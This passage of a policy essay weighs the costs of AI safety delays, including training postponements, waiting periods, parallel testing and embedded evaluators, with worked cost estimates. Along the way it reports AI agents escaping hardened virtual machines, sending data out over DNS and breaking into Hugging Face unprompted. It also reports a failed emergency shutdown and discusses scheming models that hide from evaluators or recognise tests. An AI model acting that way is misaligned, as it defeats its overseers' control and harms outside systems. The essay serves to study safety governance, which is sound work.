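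The events of September fit this account quite well. Security engineers have known for decades that DNS can carry data out of a closed network. The failure of the shutdown is more damaging, because a company can test an emergency stop without a dangerous model. OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening these environments, and one might have expected that work to include the switch that stops a run.

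Some safety work, however, probably can't be done until the stronger models exist. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences. Those models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program), found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. Human engineers might have found some of these weaknesses in the spring, but a weaker model would probably have missed others. OpenAI also spent part of August gathering evidence that Astra and its successors were aligned, which it could not have done before those models existed.

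Suppose 50 engineers, at $1 million a year each, need three months to close one weakness and test the shutdown, for a total of $12.5 million. An 11-day stop when the race is tied costs about $4.6 billion, according to the logistic formula with the same invented values. Paying for the repair earlier would therefore have been worthwhile even if it had only a one-in-300 chance of preventing the stop.

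In the spring, the company would not have known which weakness mattered. If there were 100 equally plausible ones, closing them all would have cost $1.25 billion, still much less than the $4.6 billion cost of the stop. But if a short lead matters less, with k at 0.1 a month, the stop costs only about $0.9 billion, which is less than the cost of closing every weakness. Closing them all might still save money if it prevented several stops, which is plausible given that OpenAI had two within about two months and expects more. The calculation also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and anyone else whose systems the agents entered.

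The repair account is therefore persuasive for the broken shutdown and much of the security work, but less so for the wait for evidence about alignment. The pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, were short partly because the company was fixing things it knew how to fix. A developer that makes those repairs in advance will pause less often, but its remaining pauses will depend on open research questions and may well be longer.

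## Slowing the step from one model to the next

Anthropic postponed a training run that had not begun, whereas OpenAI's pauses interrupted runs already under way. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

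### Two ways to measure six weeks

Amodei calls the postponement "very substantial" because leads in this race are so short. If Anthropic leads by three months and its next model comes out six weeks late, it loses half its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gets a much smaller figure by estimating how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives a median delay of two to three days, or about 3% of a three-month lead. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

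Both can be right, because customers will probably get the next model about six weeks late, but other research continues in the meantime. In January the run can use methods and machines that Anthropic did not have in November, so the resulting model should be somewhat better than the one it replaces, and later models may arrive nearly on time. A company that lost only 5 to 7% of its research progress over six weeks would be delayed by two to three days. Stopping all capability research for six weeks at the start of a takeoff would cause a delay of about 15 days, according to the earlier calculation from Gan's model.

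AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which discusses limits on training compute, gives two conditions for rapid progress after a restriction. The restriction must end suddenly (or developers must find a way around it), and progress must be able to return to roughly where it would have been. Anthropic's postponement will end suddenly if the run starts in January. Whether progress can recover depends partly on when the employees Anthropic moved to safety projects return to their old work. The estimate of two to three days assumes that research doesn't stop, so it could leave out the delay caused by their absence.

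Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. That fits a low estimate of the cost of the pause, but the shares had been trading for only 11 days, and the essay announcing the pause also proposed regulation, which could have moved the price too.

### How a waiting period acts on the feedback loop

Each new model helps researchers build the next one sooner, so progress can accelerate. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. A waiting period weakens it by keeping each new model out of capability research for a set time, while researchers continue using the previous model.

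In Anthropic's experiment, the wait lasts 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer. For legislation, Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency extend the period substantially. He compares the idea to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control.

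The loss from a single wait is easy to calculate if the wait is shorter than the time between models:

delay = length of wait × (1 − research speed with old model / research speed with new model)

If the new model makes research 50% faster than the old one did, a 14-day wait delays research by 14 × (1 − 1/1.5), or 4.7 days. The table below repeats this calculation over several generations. Using invented numbers, it assumes that each model takes as much research as today's model could support in 120 days and makes research 50% faster than its predecessor did.

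| Model | Finished without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| 2 | Day 200 | Day 205 | Day 220 |
| 3 | Day 253 | Day 263 | Day 293 |
| 4 | Day 289 | Day 303 | Day 347 |
| 5 | Day 313 | Day 331 | Day 384 |
| 6 | Day 328 | Day 352 | Day 416 |

The 14-day wait delays the sixth model by 23 days, and the 60-day wait delays it by 87 days. The waits matter most near the end, when models follow each other quickly. The 60-day wait lengthens the gap between the fifth and sixth models from 16 days to 31, because the researchers spend most of that gap working with the third model while the fourth and fifth are still in their waiting periods.

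Anthropic's experiment probably sets the company back much less than this at first. METR estimated that the company is making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If its researchers worked without any AI for 14 days, they would lose about six days of progress. But they keep the previous model, and if that model made progress 1.5 times as fast, they would lose less than two days.

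The loss would be smaller still if AI contributes less than METR thinks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power, which explains part of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. If AI accounts for half of a doubling, it makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, and 14 days without any AI would delay progress by about four days.

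A waiting period may also add no delay, because the researchers would not have had the model yet anyway. In the 28-week plan, training ends after week 18 and the danger tests end after week 21. A 14-day wait after training would end in week 20, so it would not delay access at a developer that already keeps the model from its researchers until the tests are over. If the developer would otherwise give them access right after training, the same wait would delay their use of the better model by two weeks. A 90-day wait would run until about week 31 and delay their access in both cases.

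### The AI Futures estimates

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI speeds up its own development. It takes the growth of computing as given, at about 180% a year (ronbodkin 2026, *AI Takeoff*), and calculates how much faster research moves as AI takes over more of it. The abilities that matter include coding and "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running. With a waiting period, the AI that helps with research in the simulation is always somewhat older than the newest one. Many inputs are uncertain, so the forecasters run the model with a range of values for each and report the median result.

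The results refer to two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AIs alone for its research than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Cost if tied with a rival |
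|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed once, by six weeks | 2–3 days | 2–3 days | $0.8–1.2 billion |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | $11 billion |
| 60–90-day wait throughout the takeoff | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | $35–42 billion |

The delays are Lifland's medians. Lifland gives a single postponement figure for dangerous capabilities in general, and the table uses it for both milestones. The last column uses the logistic formula with the same invented prize and value of k as before, and assumes that the first developer to reach TED-AI wins and that the rival doesn't wait.

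A single six-week postponement thus sets a company back much less than a two-week wait repeated with every model, even though its announced length is three times as long. The postponement happens while plenty of other research goes on, and the company can make up most of the loss afterwards. Each repeated wait keeps the company from using an AI that would have done a larger share of the research.

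Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model up to superintelligence, a later milestone than TED-AI. They found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. These delays are longer than Lifland's figures for TED-AI, as expected if the delay keeps accumulating, but Gould and Bostock consider them small. Amodei had written that risk could fall greatly if pacing gained "even an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock explain that the waits add much less time because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

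### How uncertain the estimates are

Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also rests on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law that covered only major new models would cause less delay.

The model recently failed to predict an important development. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that, in August, even its most aggressive version implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. They looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusions. They now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and give a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028.

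Other reasonable assumptions lead to very different dates. ronbodkin built a variant in which AI is slow to learn one part of research taste, judging whether an improvement on a test will also be useful in the real world. This is hard to learn because the feedback is slow and the tests are easy to game. In this variant, TED-AI arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if AI learns this skill as fast as the AI Futures Model assumes for research taste in general. That 20-month difference is far larger than the effect of any of the waiting periods.

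The effect of a waiting period probably depends on the same assumption. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes a much longer lag of perhaps nine months, notes that such a rule causes more delay if takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, successive models differ less in how much they help with research, so a company loses little by using the older one. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore expect a waiting period to cause little delay, which may make them more willing to accept it.

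### What the wait covers

A waiting period needs a clear starting point, and modern training doesn't provide one. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and keep training them. If the waiting period applies only to a large jump in ability, a company could introduce a series of small improvements without waiting.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to close this gap. The rule would cover a whole family of models once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements would add up. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the period had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release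 a particular checkpoint early, for example to fight a harmful model that was already causing damage.

Under this proposal, training could continue during the wait. Annawang argues that if the rule also blocked training, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods would pile up unused and could produce a sudden jump in capabilities once training resumed. Anthropic's experiment is narrower than annawang's rule because it keeps the new model out of capability research but not other internal work.

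An outsider would find it hard to check either version. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland explains that a company could break the rule by using computers that nobody monitors effectively. An inspector would need to know what the company is using all of its computing for, even though the rule doesn't mention computing.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model be allowed to help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to help build its successor, since that work is more dangerous. Patel also fears that without this rule, leading companies will stop releasing anything close to their best models, because preparing a release takes effort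 that they could put into research.

This version would delay a developer more than Amodei's. In the overlapping 28-week plan, a 90-day wait would end in about week 31 if it started after training, but in about week 36 if it started at the release in week 23. Research would then have to wait for the release, so any problem with the misuse filters would delay both. A developer would have a strong reason to build the filters early, but also to release the model before they were good enough.

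### Whether a small delay still buys safety

Anthropic's postponement may make the next model safer even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive, because more safety work can be finished before the training run starts. A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as training has produced something worth stealing, so better security helps most if it is ready before then. If all of the more than 100 reassigned employees worked on safety for six weeks, they would do over 600 person-weeks of work, or more than 11 person-years. Anthropic could have reassigned them without postponing the run, but some of their work would then have come too late for its start.

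Better security can even protect a company's lead. Suppose that a rival could wipe out a three-month lead by stealing the next model, and that the postponement costs 2.5 days of that lead. The postponement then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft by 2.7 percentage points, say from 10% to just over 7%. That seems achievable. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a SAR soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the weights too. But if the postponement really costs six weeks of lead, as in Amodei's comparison, it would have to lower the chance of theft by 46 points. The case for the postponement as a way of staying ahead therefore depends on which of the two measures of delay is right. (Neither calculation counts the harm that a thief could do with the model.)

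The benefit of six weeks for alignment is harder to estimate. A company can change the data and methods for the whole run before pretraining starts, but afterwards it can only correct the result or repeat the work. Extra time before pretraining helps only if researchers already know roughly what to change. Lifland does not think they are just a year or two from being able to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. On this view, six weeks of work may improve the next model but would do little to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. Amodei is more hopeful and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

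Gan's other paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, suggests that a good deal of safety is possible without any delay. In its simulation, a lab shifts computing from customers to safety research, especially early in the takeoff. Capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested, which also cuts capability research, lowers the probability by less than one percentage point more. The result depends on an assumed relationship between computing and safety knowledge, and the shift leaves customers with less service. The paper still shows that an estimate of a measure's safety benefit should count more than the days gained.

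Some days of delay are also worth more than others. AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with alignment research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause that ends before the critical period may add no time to it, and recommends measures that people can adjust as they learn more. A waiting period fits this advice fairly well, because it causes most of its delay late and an agency can lengthen it. It also postpones the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

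Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, still considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now says Amodei's proposal would reduce the speed to 85. If there are six more generations of Claude, which is Häggström's optimistic guess, the waits would total 84 days. The effective delay would be shorter because research would continue during each wait.

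As a minimum period for testing, though, 14 days is much longer than the 24 hours that Anthropic gave its review of Claude Mythos Preview in February. That review did not test the model enough on long tasks, and annawang expects more capable models to have more problems that appear only over long tasks, in large groups of agents or in models with lasting memory. Testers with two weeks could look for some of these problems before the model works on its successor. If the researchers were not going to use the model any sooner, the minimum would cause no delay, but it would still stop a hurried manager from cutting the tests to a day.

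## Running safety work in parallel with development

A two-week test adds no delay if testers can run it while the model is still in training. The developer needs more staff and machines early, and it has to repeat some of the work if the finished model differs from the tested version, but it waits less at the end. For a developer in a close race, trading a delay cost for a fixed cost is usually worthwhile, provided that the early work improves safety nearly as much as later work would.

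### Testing unfinished versions

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that they also examine the training run. The main worry is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. To escape detection, a scheming model must avoid obvious misbehaviour wherever its developer could notice, and its reasoning must be too hard to follow for people to guess what it would do elsewhere. A model may not yet meet both conditions partway through training. Apollo Research is very uncertain, but considers it likely that scheming is much easier to detect during training than afterwards.

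The proposal describes three kinds of access, which a developer could grant gradually:

1. Checkpoint tests. The evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on saved versions of the model and returns the transcripts. If the developer lets the evaluator question those versions directly, the evaluator can also follow up on anything odd.
2. Data inspections. The evaluator looks at the example answers, the training tasks, the programs that score them and the model's attempts. A checkpoint test can show that a model cheats, but only the data can show whether training rewarded it for cheating.
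3. Process reviews. The developer records each change it made to the run and the observation that prompted it.

Process reviews deal with a weakness of early testing. When testers find bad behaviour, the developer can change the training to remove it. Each repair may be reasonable, but some will only hide the behaviour. If one in five repairs does this, a developer that makes five has a 67% chance of having hidden at least one fault, which its final tests will not show.

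Apollo Research does not expect these assessments to delay releases. The larger obstacle is that developers want to keep their training data and algorithms secret. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. An algorithm is harder to protect because it may fit into a few sentences, and once an evaluator has learned it, only a confidentiality agreement keeps it secret. Apollo Research therefore suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

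The developer also has to decide when to test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks. It also suggests retesting after major changes to a system, such as adding web search, and after outside research that might bring out new abilities.

Testers can write some tests before the model exists. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. Under the earlier assumptions about Anthropic's next model, each day of delay costs about $13.5 million in profit, so all twenty flaws would cost less than a four-hour delay.

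### Building safeguards before a model needs them

Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 safeguards in parallel with model development. Its policy required these stricter safeguards for models able to give people with basic scientific training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below that threshold but had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. After launching it, the company decided to have the stricter safeguards ready for its next, most advanced model, whether or not that model needed them. It did so partly because it expected the first version of the safeguards to need several rounds of repair.

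Anthropic tested its new safety classifiers on an existing model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before Claude Opus 4 was ready. With the security company HackerOne, it offered rewards to anyone who found a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous questions. It then moved the classifiers to Claude Opus 4 and made the reward programme permanent.

Some safeguards hardly depend on the model. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its network and required two people to approve certain actions. Both measures protect any model's weights. The classifiers needed more guesswork, because somebody had to decide in advance which questions were dangerous enough to block.

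A developer that builds early may pay for safeguards that its next model doesn't need. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million, and building them only after a bad test result would delay the release by five weeks and lose the developer about $470 million in profit. Building early is then worthwhile if the chance of needing them is above about 11%. The true break-even point is probably lower, since a later model can use the same safeguards.

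### Applying safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. It kept testing, with the option of removing the safeguards if the model proved less dangerous than feared. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before, but Anthropic could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic explains that this judgement takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which made modest gains on these tests, under the older ASL-2 standard, so only Opus 4 carried the extra running cost.

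Even with the precaution, Anthropic had to do some testing before the launch to establish that Opus 4 didn't need the next level, ASL-4. But showing that a model is below a distant threshold is easier than deciding which side of a near one it is on.

The saving is roughly the difference between the cost of waiting and the cost of a safeguard that may be unnecessary. Suppose the tests need another eight weeks, and the company spends $10 billion a year on running the models. Using the first generation of classifiers for those eight weeks, which added about 24% to computing costs, would cost about $365 million. The newer system, which adds about 1%, would cost about $15 million. Waiting eight weeks would cost about $760 million in profit under the same assumptions as before. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the company would have needed the classifiers anyway, so the money spent on them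 is not wasted.

This method makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to its promises. In the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a commenter asked how Anthropic distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one it only treats as if it had, and whether this distinction meant that the company had not technically broken an earlier commitment. A company that applies the safeguards provisionally also has less reason to finish the tests, since nothing is held up until they are done.

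### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors who work alongside staff in some banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of the training process as well as the finished model. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six people from METR started in October and that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

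Embedded evaluators save time mainly because they already know the company's systems when the final version arrives. A visiting team has to get its tools working and adapt its tests before it can learn much. If this setup takes two weeks of a three-week test, an embedded team can do it during training and needs only one week at the end.

Embedded evaluators can also see dangers that no test of a finished model would reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, for example whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

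Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, roughly the profit it would lose from 15 days of delayed releases. The money also funds attacking models and testing safeguards, so embedding alone costs less. If embedding shortens two final tests a year by two weeks each, the profit from earlier releases would probably cover its cost, even without counting the safety benefit.

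METR published the first result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. It examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened and to describe which important evidence was missing, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust, though they can't check the missing evidence.

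OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ.

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. It covers training, evaluations and internal use.
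- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to checkpoints, the model's attempts and monitoring records, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks, starting in early December, of reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
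- Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's September 12 promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from AI safety researchers.

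Funding is a problem for both companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying Accenture, even though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing, devices and desks. That protects Transluce's independence, but a nonprofit can't cover every developer's training runs on those terms unless somebody else pays its staff.

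### What overlap saves in the 28-week plan

In the 28-week plan, the developer does five tasks one after another, including five weeks of building safeguards and three weeks of danger tests. If engineers build the safeguards during training, the developer saves up to five weeks. If testers work on early versions of the model and leave only a one-week check for the final version, the developer saves up to two more. The release could then come as early as week 21.

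Some of the early work will turn out to be wrong. The expected rework is the chance of having to redo a piece of work multiplied by the weeks it takes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the safeguards need four more weeks because the finished model can do something unexpected, and a 20% chance that the final check finds a fault that takes six weeks of further training and testing to fix:

expected saving = 7 − (0.3 × 4) − (0.2 × 6) = 4.6 weeks

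The developer never experiences the average. If the two problems are independent and any rework has to happen in sequence, there are four possible outcomes:

| What happens | Chance | Release | Compared with week 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rework | 56% | Week 21 | 7 weeks earlier |
| Safeguards need rework | 24% | Week 25 | 3 weeks earlier |
| Model needs rework | 14% | Week 27 | 1 week earlier |
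| Both need rework | 6% | Week 31 | 3 weeks later |

Most of the time saved comes from building the safeguards early, which saves 3.8 weeks on average and would save a week even if the rework were certain. Testing early saves only 0.8 weeks, and it would add time if the chance of a late fault were above one in three. A developer with little confidence in its early tests should therefore still build safeguards during training but keep the full three weeks of final testing.

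The 20% should include only faults caused by overlap. A three-week test at the end might also have found a fault that takes six weeks to fix, and early tests may find it sooner, when there is less training to repeat. If the plan without overlap has a 15% chance of such a fault, only the remaining five percentage points belong in the formula, and the expected saving rises to 5.5 weeks.

Under the earlier assumptions, releasing 4.6 weeks earlier is worth about $435 million in profit. Throwing away six weeks of work on the hypothetical $20 billion cluster would waste about $557 million of machine time, and a 20% chance of this gives an expected cost of $111 million. Four weeks of rework by 50 engineers, at $1 million a year each, would add less than $4 million. Running safety work in parallel is still clearly worthwhile, even if the delay matters only for sales.

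### Lessons from car doors and vaccines

Manufacturers have overlapped design tasks for decades. Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, warn that careless overlap can raise costs and make the product worse. For any pair of tasks, they consider how early the first produces information close to its final form, and how much of the second people have to redo when that information changes. They apply this framework to electronic pagers and car doors.

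Some AI safety work is easier to start early than other work. Limits on how fast data can leave a network need almost no change when a model becomes better at biology, so engineers can start on them at any time. Misuse classifiers need some retraining. Evidence that a model is not deceiving its developer is the hardest to gather early, because deceptive behaviour may appear late in training and a small change in the model can make the old evidence worthless.

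The comparison with car design fails partly because an AI developer can't freeze what a model will be able to do while continuing to train it. The team that shapes a car door can freeze its outline early, so the people making the tools can rely on it. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which a door doesn't do when it is measured.

In 2020, vaccine makers began mass-producing Covid-19 vaccines before the final trials had finished, with governments carrying much of the financial risk. The doses would be worthless if a trial failed, but they could ship almost at once if it succeeded. In the United States, vaccinations began three days after the first authorisation. The makers had taken on a fixed cost to avoid a delay cost, without shortening the trials.

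Here too, the comparison holds only partly. The doses in the warehouse were the same product as the doses in the trial, so the results applied to them directly. A checkpoint from week 14, however, is not the model that customers will use in week 21. A dangerous model can also do harm inside the company during training, whereas an unused dose harms nobody. Finally, a regulator had to approve the doses before the public could receive them. A developer that prepares its launch while tests continue faces no such check unless it creates one itself, and the money it has already spent gives it a reason to interpret ambiguous results favorably.

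### Research that extra staff cannot shorten

Safety tasks can overlap with development if they fit into the months when a model is in training. Alignment researcher Nate Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that some alignment research takes far longer and has to happen in sequence. In his simplified example, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years. A large enough group can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years no matter how many people work on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, shortening that time by two years is fatal, even if the world gains all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange.

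Soares cites studying how an existing AI thinks as work that divides well, since many people can make observations in parallel. Theory divides badly because people first need the right concepts. In the worst case, a new generation of researchers has to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone can see what is wrong with it. Soares also doubts that adding talented people helps much, because each tends to pursue a new direction.

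Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from bacteria, because models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that another year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. Soares had already rejected a version of this argument in a dialogue where a fictional capabilities researcher complains that alignment is harder without an artificial mind to examine.

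Extending the example shows where the two differ. Suppose dangerous AI arrives in year 26 and models worth studying appear in year 22. The 25-year theory is finished in time, but a five-year study that needs those models falls a year short. An extra year after year 22 lets the study finish, while an extra year before then delays both dates and leaves the study still a year short. Now suppose companies hurry, so that useful models appear in year 19 and dangerous ones in year 24. The study is then finished in time but the theory isn't. Which schedule is better depends on whether safety requires the theory, and nobody has shown either way.

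Several commenters on Soares's essay doubted its claim. One pointed out that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering has sped up enormously in wartime. Another thought that a practical craft of alignment might be good enough for each generation of AI, which could then help people align the next. The reply to the engineering comparison was that engineers can work in parallel only once somebody knows what to build, and that alignment has not reached that stage. In 2026, engineers and researchers made misuse classifiers far cheaper and improved the monitoring of agents within months, which gives the commenters some support. But both measures contain models that may be misaligned, so this progress does not test Soares's claim about aligning much stronger ones.

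AI agents could add enormous numbers of researchers without removing this limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and machines or the means of dividing up their work and combining the results. Improving a robot factory, for example, takes several rounds of finding a change, making it and testing it. Without a good simulator that lets people test many changes at once, adding staff can't remove these rounds. If capability research has better simulators and automatic scoring than alignment research, agents will speed it up more, and alignment will become the critical path even at a company that spends equally on both.

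Safety research that runs in parallel with development has no delay cost if it starts early enough. A developer that starts it only when a model reaches a threshold can't recover the lost time by spending more money.

### Where early work fails

The finished model may differ from the version evaluators tested. An evaluator who relied on results from older models would have missed the DNA-screening fault that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. The final check therefore has to repeat the most important early tests as well as cover what they left out.

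A safeguard built early may also address the wrong danger. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its new classifiers screened only for help with biological weapons, a sensible priority at the time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked outside systems on their own initiative, which a filter on customers' biology questions does nothing to prevent. If a developer expects three dangers to be equally likely to appear first and can prepare for only one, it has a two-in-three chance of still having to build a safeguard late. Parts that help with more than one danger, such as tools for quickly training a classifier from a written list of rules, are therefore worth building first.

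Safety work that starts early can also fall short. Anthropic had been developing misuse classifiers for almost two years and still had to hold back the launches that Johnson describes, because the classifiers weren't good enough. The early work presumably shortened the delay, but an estimate that assumed it would eliminate the delay would have been wrong.

A correct test result can come too late to be useful. If an inspector finds a problem with the pretraining data in week 10, the developer has to discard ten weeks of work or try to correct the model afterwards. In the 21-week plan, testers finish the final check in week 19, so a fault that takes more than two weeks to fix will delay the release. The schedule should show the last day on which each early test's result could still change something with a reasonable amount of work.

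The public may learn of a result even later than the developer. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published report can cover only models already on sale. This arrangement may help the company prevent harm, but it gives outsiders no chance to object before a launch.

### Signs that parallel work has become a formality

Safety tests run in parallel with training can easily end up having no effect on it, even if nobody intends this, because training continues whether or not people read the results. The clearest warning sign is that nobody can name a change to a training run that resulted from an early test. A company whose models never fail such tests may be very good at training, but it is more likely to be running easy tests. The decision records that Apollo Research wants developers to keep would show anyone with permission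 to see them whether the tests affect training.

Evaluators told Axios that they often share a single rate-limited connection to a model and hit the limit before they can complete a thorough evaluation. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed this to the fact that companies don't have to give access, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who works inside the company for months has even more to lose by annoying it.

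Refused requests are worth counting. Transluce plans to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It may, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. A few refusals are normal in a business with valuable secrets, but repeated refusals on the same subject, or a report whose main conclusions rest on evidence that outsiders may not see, suggest that the evaluators are there partly for show.

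A company's schedule can also show that it skipped a safety check. In the 21-week plan, two weeks of earlier testing count only if the one-week final check is done. If training overruns by a week and the company still releases in week 21 without shortening anything else, it has dropped the final check and launched a model that nobody outside the training team has tested.

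## Rules that delay every developer at once

A developer that runs its safety work in parallel with development still has to wait for some of it, such as the final check of the finished model. A rule that binds every competing developer at the same time makes this delay much less harmful to its chance of winning. In the logistic formula, that chance depends only on the developer's lead, which stays the same if both developers lose a month.

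If two tied developers compete for the hypothetical $100 billion prize and one waits a month alone, it loses $12.5 billion in expected winnings. If both wait, each still expects to win $50 billion, only a month later. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, that delay costs each of them $125 million, a hundredth as much, plus whatever the postponed model would have earned that month. A $1 billion engineering bill costs a developer the same amount whether or not its rival also pays one. Coordination therefore removes most of the cost of delay but doesn't reduce a fixed cost. A developer can often bear a fixed cost alone, because paying it doesn't change the lead. Running costs fall in between, since customers have less reason to switch to a rival with the same overhead.

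### A common rule in Gan's model

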